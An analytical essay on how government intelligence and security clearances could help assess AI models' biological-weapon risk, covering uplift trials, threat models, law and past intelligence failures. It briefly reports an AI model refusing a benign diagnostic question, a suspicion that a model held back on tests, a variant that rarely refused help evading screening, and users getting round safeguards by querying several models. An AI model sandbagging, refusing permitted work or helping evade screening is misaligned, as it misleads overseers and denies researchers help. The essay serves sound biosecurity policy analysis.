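# Using government intelligence and security clearances to assess biological risks from AI models

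## What governments know about biological threats and what AI developers know

Before releasing a new model, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They run most of these tests themselves, use contractors and government institutes for the rest, and publish a summary in a document called a system card. Governments have studied biological weapons for far longer than AI developers have. Much of what they know is classified, which means the government restricts access to it by law because its release would damage national security. To see it, a person needs a security clearance, an official finding that they may receive classified information up to a stated level. Few people who work for developers have a clearance, and few officials have worked on these models at a developer. Using government knowledge to assess a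 model therefore requires either sharing classified information with people who understand the models or giving people who already have that information access to the models.

A developer might want government intelligence to help interpret an ordinary test result. Suppose its new model does well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes as a test of whether models can help troubleshoot virology methods with both peaceful and harmful uses, scored against human experts. The developer has learned something about the model but almost nothing about the danger, because it does not know whether anyone who wants to start an epidemic is stuck on problems of this sort. Such a person may already employ a virologist, may never get far enough to need one, or may have already failed for lack of something that no chatbot supplies.

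In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, the company calculated an adjusted score of 85.0%, above its indicative threshold of 80% for the capability level it calls High. It kept the High label. But Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cautioned that its tests measure specific capabilities and do not fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm.

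Developers would like to measure uplift, which is how much an AI model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with what they could do without it. Uplift depends on the person as well as the AI model, so any estimate of it requires a threat model, a stated account of who might cause harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. The same answer from an AI model may be alarming if the threat model assumes a lone amateur but useless if it assumes a state laboratory, or the reverse.

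Developers cannot ask test subjects to make a weapon, so they measure uplift with proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that stand in for the dangerous one. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes an example in which the firm Sequitur Research had a model modify, in simulation, the DNA of three benign organisms and plan how to check its own results. Whether success on that task predicts success with something lethal is a matter of judgement, and some of the people best placed to make that judgement have done classified work.

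### The gap, and why "classified" is too small a word for it

Hersman and Nelson (2026) write in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that AI companies have no classified intelligence on states and terrorist groups, while governments lack the companies' records of suspicious users and do not fully understand what the models can do. They describe how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, carried a container of test tubes to a White House office building in 2023 to show officials what a chatbot had taught him to assemble.

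Hersman and Nelson also argue that the whole field has focused on a lone amateur with a pandemic virus and neglected states, organised groups, chemical weapons and explosives. Not everyone in national security would agree. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 experts, who ranked pandemic-capable biology above chemical attacks and saw the chief threat in a lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states. The survey responses are opinion, and so is Hersman and Nelson's suggestion that developers have retreated from safety commitments partly because they lack classified data. Hersman and Nelson name no company that dropped a test for that reason, and commercial pressure would explain the retreat just as well.

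The diagnosis also conflates three things that governments have and companies do not: secret information, legal authority to do work that would put a private party at risk of prosecution, and a view across companies and borders. They should be considered separately because the remedies differ. A clearance will let an engineer read a classified report, but it will not authorize her to run an experiment or give her access to what a suspicious customer typed into a competitor's product.

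### Secret information

Intelligence agencies try to find out who wants biological weapons, what they have attempted and where they got stuck. The sticking points matter most for a threat model, because help makes a difference only at a step where people would otherwise fail. Governments sometimes publish their conclusions without these details. The US State Department, for instance, has said openly in its arms-control compliance reports that Russia and North Korea maintain offensive biological weapons programmes. A developer cannot learn from these reports how the department knows this, which problems the programmes have solved, or whether their scientists would have any use for a language model.

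Governments also do classified research on threats, using experiments and modelling to study how an attack might work so that they can defend against it. A model's answer to a hard question might contain an error that only this research would reveal. The answer might also be correct on a point that the open literature doesn't cover. A grader without access to that research could then mark it wrong and report that the model is safer than it is.

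*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving new actors capabilities once confined to state programmes. If so, the secret history of those programmes is a rough guide to what a small group would find difficult today. It is only a rough guide because a commercial supplier may since have solved, for everybody, a problem that held up a state laboratory forty years ago.

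### How US law treats biological and nuclear secrets

Much of biology is not classified. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the general rules for classification in the United States. An official may classify information only if it is owned by, produced by or for, or controlled by the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, one of which covers weapons of mass destruction, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could be expected to cause. Basic scientific research with no clear relation to national security may not be classified. These rules normally don't apply to a university virologist who publishes in a journal, or to a developer that trains a model on that journal. There are limited exceptions, such as the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which allows the government to order a private inventor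 to keep a patent application secret.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons is Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists until officials declassify it. Lawyers call such data "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author had no clearance and had worked from open sources and interviews. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the statute to cover such work.

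In biology, officials have mostly had to ask for sensitive details to be withheld. In December 2011, the US government's biosecurity advisory board urged two journals to leave key details out of two papers on how avian influenza might spread between mammals. The board reversed itself in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and the journals published both papers that year.

No agency keeps a master list of forbidden biological facts against which to check a model's answers. The main worry is that a model will select, assemble and correct publicly available knowledge for someone who could not have done so alone. An official may classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new, but only when the government owns, produced or controls the compilation. The government therefore cannot classify the results of a developer's private tests. If the developer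 runs the same test for an agency under contract, the agency may be able to classify the questions and scores, and the developer's own safety team may then lose access to them.

### Legal authority

Access to secret information about biological weapons does not give anyone permission to test it. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its member states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. It contains no exemption for governments. A biodefence laboratory, such as the one the US Department of Homeland Security has at Fort Detrick in Maryland, has suitable facilities and a protective purpose that officials have put in writing, funded and submitted to legal review. Even there, it is hard to separate defensive work from prohibited work,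 because an experiment that shows how a weapon might work can look a lot like a step towards having one.

Criminal law restricts what private parties can do with biological agents. Under section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can be imprisoned for life. A lesser offence, with a maximum sentence of ten years, covers possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by a peaceful purpose, including bona fide research. Under Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974, legality also depends on purpose. Separate US rules list the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, require laboratories that hold them to register, and bar staff from handling them until the FBI has checked their backgrounds. Since 2004, a separate US statute has made it a crime to make or possess the smallpox virus except under the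 authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

To settle directly whether a model provides uplift, a developer would have to recruit volunteers with a little training, give half of them the model, and see who managed to produce something dangerous. No sensible company would take the legal risk. It could argue that the experiment was bona fide research, but it would have chosen the volunteers because they were not qualified to handle such an organism, and they could not lawfully work with a listed one until the government had vetted them.

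No government laboratory should run that trial either, but official authority does allow trained staff in a proper facility to check whether a particular step that a model proposes would work, and to report the answer to people cleared to hear it. Britain has begun to fund work in this general area. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a remit that includes keeping AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The funding does not by itself determine which experiments the lab may lawfully do.

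### Reach

Anthropic can see what people ask its model, Claude, but not what the same people ask ChatGPT or a free model running on their own computer, or what they order from a laboratory supplier. Marshall and colleagues warn of "safeguard arbitrage", in which someone assembles an answer from several models by asking each for the part it will provide. Each developer might see only one or two unremarkable questions.

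A government can in principle look across all AI developers and, through its allies, across borders. It can also connect an account with a purchase, a visa application or a police file. But companies do not share their records with agencies by default, and until they do, the government's view of the industry is mostly potential. Comparing records across companies does not require classified information. An office that holds none could notice the same customer in reports from three of five developers.

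### What only developers hold

A developer has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and can use them to produce versions the public never sees. The release of GPT-Rosalind-6 shows why this matters for testing. Infobae reports that the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose flagship at the time. OpenAI added no training and changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On the biological risk test, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. An agency that tested only the public product would therefore have measured a score 15 points lower. The 85.0% that OpenAI compared with its threshold counts every refusal as a correct answer, to allow for ability that safety training may be hiding.

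Outside testers depend on the developer for all of this. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several configurations of OpenAI's November flagship, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose researchers also wrote *BioTIER*, got access on October 26, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. During testing, it found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when OpenAI's classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers) were switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the fault was in a backup safeguard, but no outside tester could have found it without OpenAI's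 cooperation, and only OpenAI could have repaired it.

Usage records are the other information a government would most like to have. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 in which it had cut off people whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development. Two involved researchers seeking help with gain-of-function work, which enhances a pathogen in order to study it. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic did not take the cases as a sign of imminent attack. It concluded that state actors of concern are behind significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that they routinely get around its access controls. It also said that intent is hard to determine, particularly when a sophisticated user hides it. An intelligence service might have known about the laboratory involved, while Anthropic had the conversations.

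Once officials have identified a danger, someone still has to build a filter that blocks dangerous requests but lets a vaccine researcher's through. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model with two levels of protection, offered as Fable to everybody and as Mythos to organisations that pass a vetting process. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable still blocks most biology research tasks and hands them to an older model, Opus 5. In early testing, though, the new version blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than the previous one. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but outsiders can check this only with Anthropic's help.

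All this applies to models that a developer keeps on its own servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any government can test the model without asking, and the developer no longer sees how people use it.

### Where the models stood in late 2026

Developers report biological capability against thresholds they wrote themselves. Some began treating models as dangerous on suspicion in 2025. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models with extra safeguards that year because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

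OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses two levels, High and Critical. In the April 2025 edition, High meant that a model could meaningfully help someone with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical meant, roughly, that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process through laboratory equipment without a human. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in 2025 and did the same for the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, are also High. Because the label has stayed the same for more than a year of new models, it gives little information about how much their capabilities have changed within that level.

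Anthropic makes a similar distinction between known and novel weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon. CB-2 is the ability to functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic calls the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It had treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July, and it again judged that Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic has also adjusted its criteria slightly, and its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the year's changes.

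Anthropic's newest finding, for Mythos 5.2 in November, is also that the model falls short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, quotes the results of an exercise with expert teams. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains, fairly, that nobody outside the company can tell what number would have changed it. MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic depends on labour-intensive evaluations, and could find no new automated test for CB-2 more recent than May.

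Google DeepMind reported lower risk, though for older models. According to Marshall and colleagues, the company placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. Gemini 3 Pro did reach an earlier alert threshold, and Google took precautions with both models.

Each of these thresholds depends on a threat model. CB-2 is based on the assumption that a lack of rare expertise is the main obstacle to novel weapons. If the main obstacle in some programme were instead materials, testing, or scientists' willingness to take part, a model could cross CB-2 without adding much to the danger, or add to the danger while staying below the threshold. Intelligence on actual programmes might show what the obstacle is, but performance tests on the model cannot.

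OpenAI is close to facing the same problem at Critical, the higher of its two levels of biological capability. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate tests for High and Critical capability, and thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes small net progress on the Critical ones. The outside evaluators disagreed. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio found both gains and losses, and two leading experts thought the model weak at devising threats. thezvi also suspects that the model may have recognised the tests and held back, which is possible but unproven. OpenAI says that it has begun preparing to cross the Critical threshold and is developing four representative scenarios to inform its threat modelling and safeguards.

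## Deciding which questions need secret information

Any estimate of biological risk has to describe the attackers, and OpenAI's four scenarios for its Critical level will too. The assessor has to judge who intends harm, what skills and resources they have, which stage of the work stops them, how much the model helps at that stage, and how severe the result would be. Developers and outside researchers have concentrated on how much the model helps, since they can test that without knowing anything about real attackers. Intelligence services have more to offer on who the attackers are and what has stopped them.

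Breaking up the assessment this way makes it easier to ask a government for help. An agency can't do much with a question about how dangerous a model is, but it may be able to say whether any group it follows has been stuck on a particular kind of problem. A developer that already knows how well its model solves such problems could use that answer.

### Who might attack, and what stops them

Anyone can study the public record of biological attacks, which consists of trials, official inquiries and histories of the few groups that tried. It shows mainly that successful attacks are rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Most people do not want to commit it, and those who do seldom have deep biological expertise. Anthropic's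 chief executive, Dario Amodei, is less reassured by this because he thinks there may be many malicious people of ordinary ability. If so, a model that supplies the expertise removes much of the protection that their lack of it provides.

How much this matters depends on how many people are trying, or would try if it looked feasible, and nobody has published that number. The public record undercounts attempts because it consists largely of people who succeeded or were caught by the police. An intelligence service may also know of attempts that it quietly disrupted or that ended on their own. It will know much less about people who would begin only once a chatbot made the project look possible, because they have not yet done anything it could detect.

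Attackers' skills and resources are easier to discuss openly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang's master's project at Tsinghua University (2026), argues that evaluators' assumptions about attackers are routinely unstated or inconsistent. He proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Each has several levels, which he takes from published work on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. He wants evaluators to fill in the profile before running a test, much as medical researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data.

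A developer can do all of that without a clearance, but it can't learn from the profile which combinations exist. It can describe a team with doctoral training, a small budget and several years to work, but only an intelligence service is likely to know whether such a team is active. Anthropic has already had to make a judgement of this sort. Zhang notes that in February 2026 the company could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could use its own evaluations to measure what the model contributed, but a government that follows such programmes would have a better idea of what they could already do.

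Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, expect a model to help different attackers in different ways. Someone working alone gains information and troubleshooting advice but still has to do the physical work, which an organised group can divide among its members. States may gain the least relative to what they can already do, but a modest improvement could matter more for them because they have the staff and equipment to use it. An insider at a laboratory is already past many of the controls. These expectations are plausible, but they rest more on reasoning about attackers than on measurement.

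Open sources describe only in general terms which stage stops people from making biological weapons. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, concluded that most would-be users of AI in biotechnology would lack hands-on knowledge, materials or equipment. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, likewise thinks that models help with research and planning but much less with the physical steps. Intelligence could add particular cases. For example, one programme might have had all the materials it needed but no one able to use them, while another had the people but could never make a reliable product.

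Even a complete file on a group that abandoned its programme at an early stage cannot show whether the group could have managed the later stages. An analyst who counts where known programmes stopped will therefore learn less about the later obstacles than about the early ones.

### How much a model helps

SecureBio and its academic collaborators published the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. It has 322 troubleshooting questions, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A typical question describes a virus experiment and what went wrong, then asks for the most likely cause. The designers wanted questions that a web search would not answer. About three dozen expert virologists each took part of the test, and TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that they averaged 22.1% in their declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored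 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%. Bengio and colleagues report that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. By 2026, according to Hindustan Times, the latest models were scoring between 55% and 61%, about level with teams of top virologists.

The results are striking, but the experts' low average also shows that the test leaves out some of what virology work requires. The virologists who averaged 22.1% presumably run experiments for a living, so a person evidently does not need a high score to do the work. Nor does a model's high score show that its user could do it.

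*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) and beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. Hindustan Times reports that novices with a model scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half what the latest models scored alone.

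The best evidence about physical work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they ran eight weeks of laboratory sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

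On the main measure, four people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a model could slightly reduce the success rate or more than double it. Participants with models did have higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked within the tasks.

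The headline result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. They calculate that, at the rates they got, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial was still large and careful, and its results surprised people. Subject experts and practised forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, says it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

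That reassuring result is now more than a year old, and the participants used mid-2025 models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) have since reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials for one of the core tasks. Only 12 of them completed it, so poor lab technique looked like the main problem. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. The reanalysis found that only 29 had started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. The 12 successes are 41% of that group, compared with 21% of the original 56.

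Bad advice from the models had therefore caused some of the failures, and the 2026 models that Rodriguez and colleagues tried no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from a new trial, but it doesn't measure that uplift. The 29 people who chose correctly may also have been more capable to begin with. No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models appears to have come out by early November, when the reanalysis was published.

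The 4.16 from the computer tasks and the 1.4 from the laboratory measure different things, and Chan and colleagues advise against comparing figures from such different studies. They also think people with some university biology may gain more from a model than novices, because such people can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. About half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, though none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. On the one task where the researchers could check, prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much a model helped. The trial did not test teams of experts. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at something new is difficult to define.

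Intelligence is a poor substitute for a trial, but it could show whether real attackers use these models and whether the models help them. Bengio and colleagues write that relevant data is "often classified", particularly data on state actors' use of AI. They also cite legal limits on such research and the danger that its findings may be harmful to share. In their view, these obstacles together add to an already substantial uncertainty about the size of the risk.

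That modest claim does not imply that governments already hold the answer in secret. Bengio and colleagues also describe a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables people with little knowledge. Evidence of real use by states would bear much more on AI's effect on experts than on its effect on novices.

### How severe the result would be

Assessing severity depends less on secret information about people. Epidemiologists publish models of how diseases spread, which can be checked against past outbreaks. Chan and colleagues point out that novelty alone does not make a biological design dangerous, and that an agent capable of large-scale harm would probably need several other properties at once. An outside expert can use that reasoning to judge whether an AI model's output is worrying or merely unusual.

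Besides their classified research on threats, governments know the weaknesses in their own defences, such as how soon they would detect an outbreak or how much of a treatment they have stockpiled. An assessor may be able to decide which tests to run first without these details, knowing only that one broad class of attack would be much harder to contain than another.

### A calculation with invented numbers

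A rough calculation shows why information about attackers could matter so much. Let N be the number of serious attempts per decade, p the chance that each would succeed without AI, and U the factor by which a model multiplies that chance. Then

expected successes per decade = N × p × U.

The ranges for N and p below are made up. The range for U comes from Hong and colleagues, who estimated uplift for a single laboratory task, so applying it to a whole attack is a deliberate misuse.

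| Input | Low | Middle | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per decade (N) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of success without AI (p) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| Uplift (U) | 0.74 | 1.42 | 2.62 | 3.5 |

The middle values give 0.0142 successes per decade, or about one in 700 years. The low values give about one in 135,000 years, and the high values give more than two per decade. Uplift (U) contributes little to that spread. With the other inputs at their middle values, moving U from low to high raises the estimate from 0.0074 to 0.0262 successes per decade, while moving N from low to high raises it from 0.0014 to 0.142.

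A slightly more careful calculation treats the three quantities as independent, each with a bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale and its range as a 95% interval. The top of the resulting interval is about 760 times the bottom. A trial that measured U exactly would reduce this ratio to about 670. Perfect intelligence on the number of attempts would, on its own, reduce the ratio to about 120.

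Developers should keep running trials rather than wait for a briefing. A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much risk the model adds, which is N × p × (U − 1), rather than the total risk, which is N × p × U. If U is 1, the model adds nothing, however many attackers there are. If U is 0.74, the attackers would do better without it. Intelligence about N and p can't show whether U is above or below 1, so developers need the uplift evidence first. They can then use information about attackers to judge how much the uplift matters.

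Moving from a single task to a whole attack can also change the answer a great deal. Olvera gives the example of a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. She argues that help with a few steps would still leave the odds extremely low. That is correct, but the proportional increase could be large. If a model multiplied the chance of success at one step by 1.42, it would also multiply the chance for the whole project by 1.42. If it did so at all seven steps, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to about 9%, nearly twelve times as high.

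In practice, someone who is good at one step is probably good at others, so the steps are not independent, and an attacker with time can retry a failed step. The need to succeed at every step also makes trials harder to run. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, explains that only about 6% of participants succeeded at all three core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could change the result.

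A government may not know N or p either. Intelligence services have made serious mistakes about biological programmes, and a briefing might leave both ranges nearly as wide as before. The calculation shows where good information would be valuable, if anyone has it.

### Two errors that follow from missing threat information

A developer that doesn't know who its attackers are may protect against the wrong ones. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a model multiplies an amateur's one-in-a-million chance of success by 100 and a trained team's one-in-100 chance by only 1.5. The model has then added about one in 10,000 to the amateur's chance and one in 200 to the team's. Amateurs would have to outnumber teams by about 50 to 1 before they accounted for more of the added risk.

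A developer that looked only at the uplift factor would spend its effort on questions that beginners ask. Its filters might block elementary explanations but let through the expert troubleshooting that a trained team needs, because it looks like ordinary research. Similarly, a filter on planning questions does little to stop a group that has finished planning and is stuck at another stage. Anthropic disclosed in September that state actors of concern routinely get around its access controls, which suggests that the risk of guarding against the wrong attackers is more than hypothetical.

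The other error is to refuse people who should get help. A developer that cannot tell which questions matter to an attacker will tend to block all related questions. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a researcher's question about how a method for preparing patient samples works. Doctors use such methods to help identify an infection from the DNA in a sample. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds, but the older Opus 5 and all the open-weight models in the comparison answered. A colleague with expertise in the method scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%.

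This example involves only one question and one grader, but it illustrates a problem more serious than annoyance. The researcher can switch to an open-weight model, but so can an attacker, and the developer will then never see the attacker's questions.

Some needless refusals happen because filters are inaccurate, and better threat information would not fix those. bede.im describes a week in which Opus refused test questions about the structure of DNA but freely discussed the genomics of disease-causing viruses. Recognizing that mistake doesn't require secret information. When a filter works as intended but still blocks useful research, its designers might be able to narrow what it blocks if they knew which kinds of help an attacker lacks.

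### The case that open evidence is enough

Developers have so far made their main decisions about biological safeguards without secret information. When several of them added precautions in 2025, they relied on their own inconclusive tests, and it is hard to think of a classified report that should have changed their minds. Evidence of an interested group would only have supported what they were already doing, and a report that no known group was interested would not have been reassuring for long, because a model stays available to groups that form later.

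Many safeguards also work without knowledge of who might attempt an attack. A filter that blocks dangerous instructions blocks them for amateurs and state scientists alike, and a company can screen orders for synthetic DNA without knowing which terrorist might place one. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine measures, from the research organisation RAND, that restrict dangerous information, make materials harder to get, and detect and deter misuse.

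Open studies can also provide better evidence, because outsiders can check and correct them. Rodriguez and colleagues could show that 29 people, not 56, had a workable plan only because they had access to the trial's records and were free to publish. If an agency had run the trial in secret, policy might still be based on the first interpretation. Open research is also cheap by industry standards. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million and says the main barrier to running more is a shortage of people who can organise them. Its researcher would like one every six months. A developer with a fixed amount of money and attention might well learn more from two such trials a year than from getting security clearances for a dozen employees.

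National security researchers have themselves studied these risks without secret information. RAND (2024), which tested whether language models helped teams plan biological attacks, stated that it used no classified information and did not require its researchers to have clearances. The study found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model. Whether or not that result still holds, other researchers could read the method and debate it.

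The argument is strongest when a safeguard imposes little burden and the harm would be enormous. With the invented figures and an uplift of 1.42, the model adds between 0.000042 and 0.42 successful attacks per decade, depending on N and p. A developer might consider a narrow filter worthwhile if it prevented even 0.00001 attacks per decade, since an attack might start a pandemic. Every combination in the table exceeds that figure, so the developer should install the filter. No agency estimate within those ranges of N and p would change that decision.

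Now suppose the safeguard is to refuse a whole area of biology, including to people who develop vaccines. The developer might reasonably adopt it only if it would prevent at least 0.01 attacks per decade. The middle values in the table give 0.0042, which is too low, but the high values give far more than 0.01. Information about attackers could therefore lead the developer to either adopt or reject the safeguard.

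Developers will probably face more choices of the second kind. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's nine measures, told Axios in August 2026 that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed." As models approach the thresholds for expert teams and state programmes, safeguards will restrict more valuable work, and developers have no laboratory trial of such users to consult. It is even harder to decide which foreign institutions may have a less restricted biology model without knowing what those institutions do.

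METR's proposal for twice-yearly trials assumes that a developer can tighten its safeguards if a later result is bad. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do that, so it has more reason to seek any information that might change its mind before publishing, including from a government.

The developer should start by writing down the decision it faces and the attackers it has assumed, then try different assumptions about the facts it doesn't know and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the developer has a question for an agency, usually a narrow one. It might ask whether groups with trained staff but little money have failed mainly because they lacked expertise or because they lacked materials. If the developer would choose the same safeguards either way, it doesn't need to ask.

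## Judging how far government intelligence can be trusted

Suppose an agency tells the developer that groups with trained staff have failed mainly because they lacked expertise. The developer tightens its filter on expert troubleshooting and so refuses many vaccine researchers. If the agency is wrong, those researchers have lost useful help with no benefit to security, and the developer may have neglected what attackers do need. Intelligence services have made serious mistakes about biological weapons. They missed most of a huge Soviet programme, and in Iraq they described one that no longer existed.

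### The Soviet programme behind Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that took formal custody of the Biological Weapons Convention when it opened for signature in 1972. Over the next few years it secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines, which some of its institutes did produce. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

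In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US intelligence suspected a leak from the site. Several respected American scientists found the meat story plausible, and the argument lasted more than a decade. President Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military was responsible. Two years later Matthew Meselson, who had once leaned towards the Soviet explanation, and his colleagues published a study in *Science* showing that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the site.

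The agencies were right about Sverdlovsk but had little idea of Biopreparat's scale or purpose until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Biopreparat had been running for about fifteen years by then. British and US officials confronted the Soviet leadership in 1990, and their inspectors visited four of the sites in January 1991. Biopreparat's deputy head, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992 and supplied much more information.

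In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins, nicknamed "yellow rain", in South-East Asia. The accusation now looks weak, because Meselson and other scientists later found that yellow spots collected as evidence were bee droppings. The US government has never withdrawn the accusation.

### Iraq and Curveball

President George W. Bush set up the Silberman-Robb Commission in 2004 to find out why US agencies had been wrong about Iraq's weapons. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq, published in 2005, reports that the agencies had earlier underestimated the country's biological programme. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq had made 30,165 litres and had filled bombs and missile warheads with some of it.

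The agencies learned the true scale of Iraq's weapons programmes only in 1995. That year, UN inspectors confronted Iraq with evidence of suspicious imports, and Hussein Kamil, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the programmes, defected. Kamil also told the inspectors that he had ordered the weapons destroyed. This was true, as investigators established after the 2003 invasion, but Iraq had lied so often that the agencies kept looking for what it might still be hiding.

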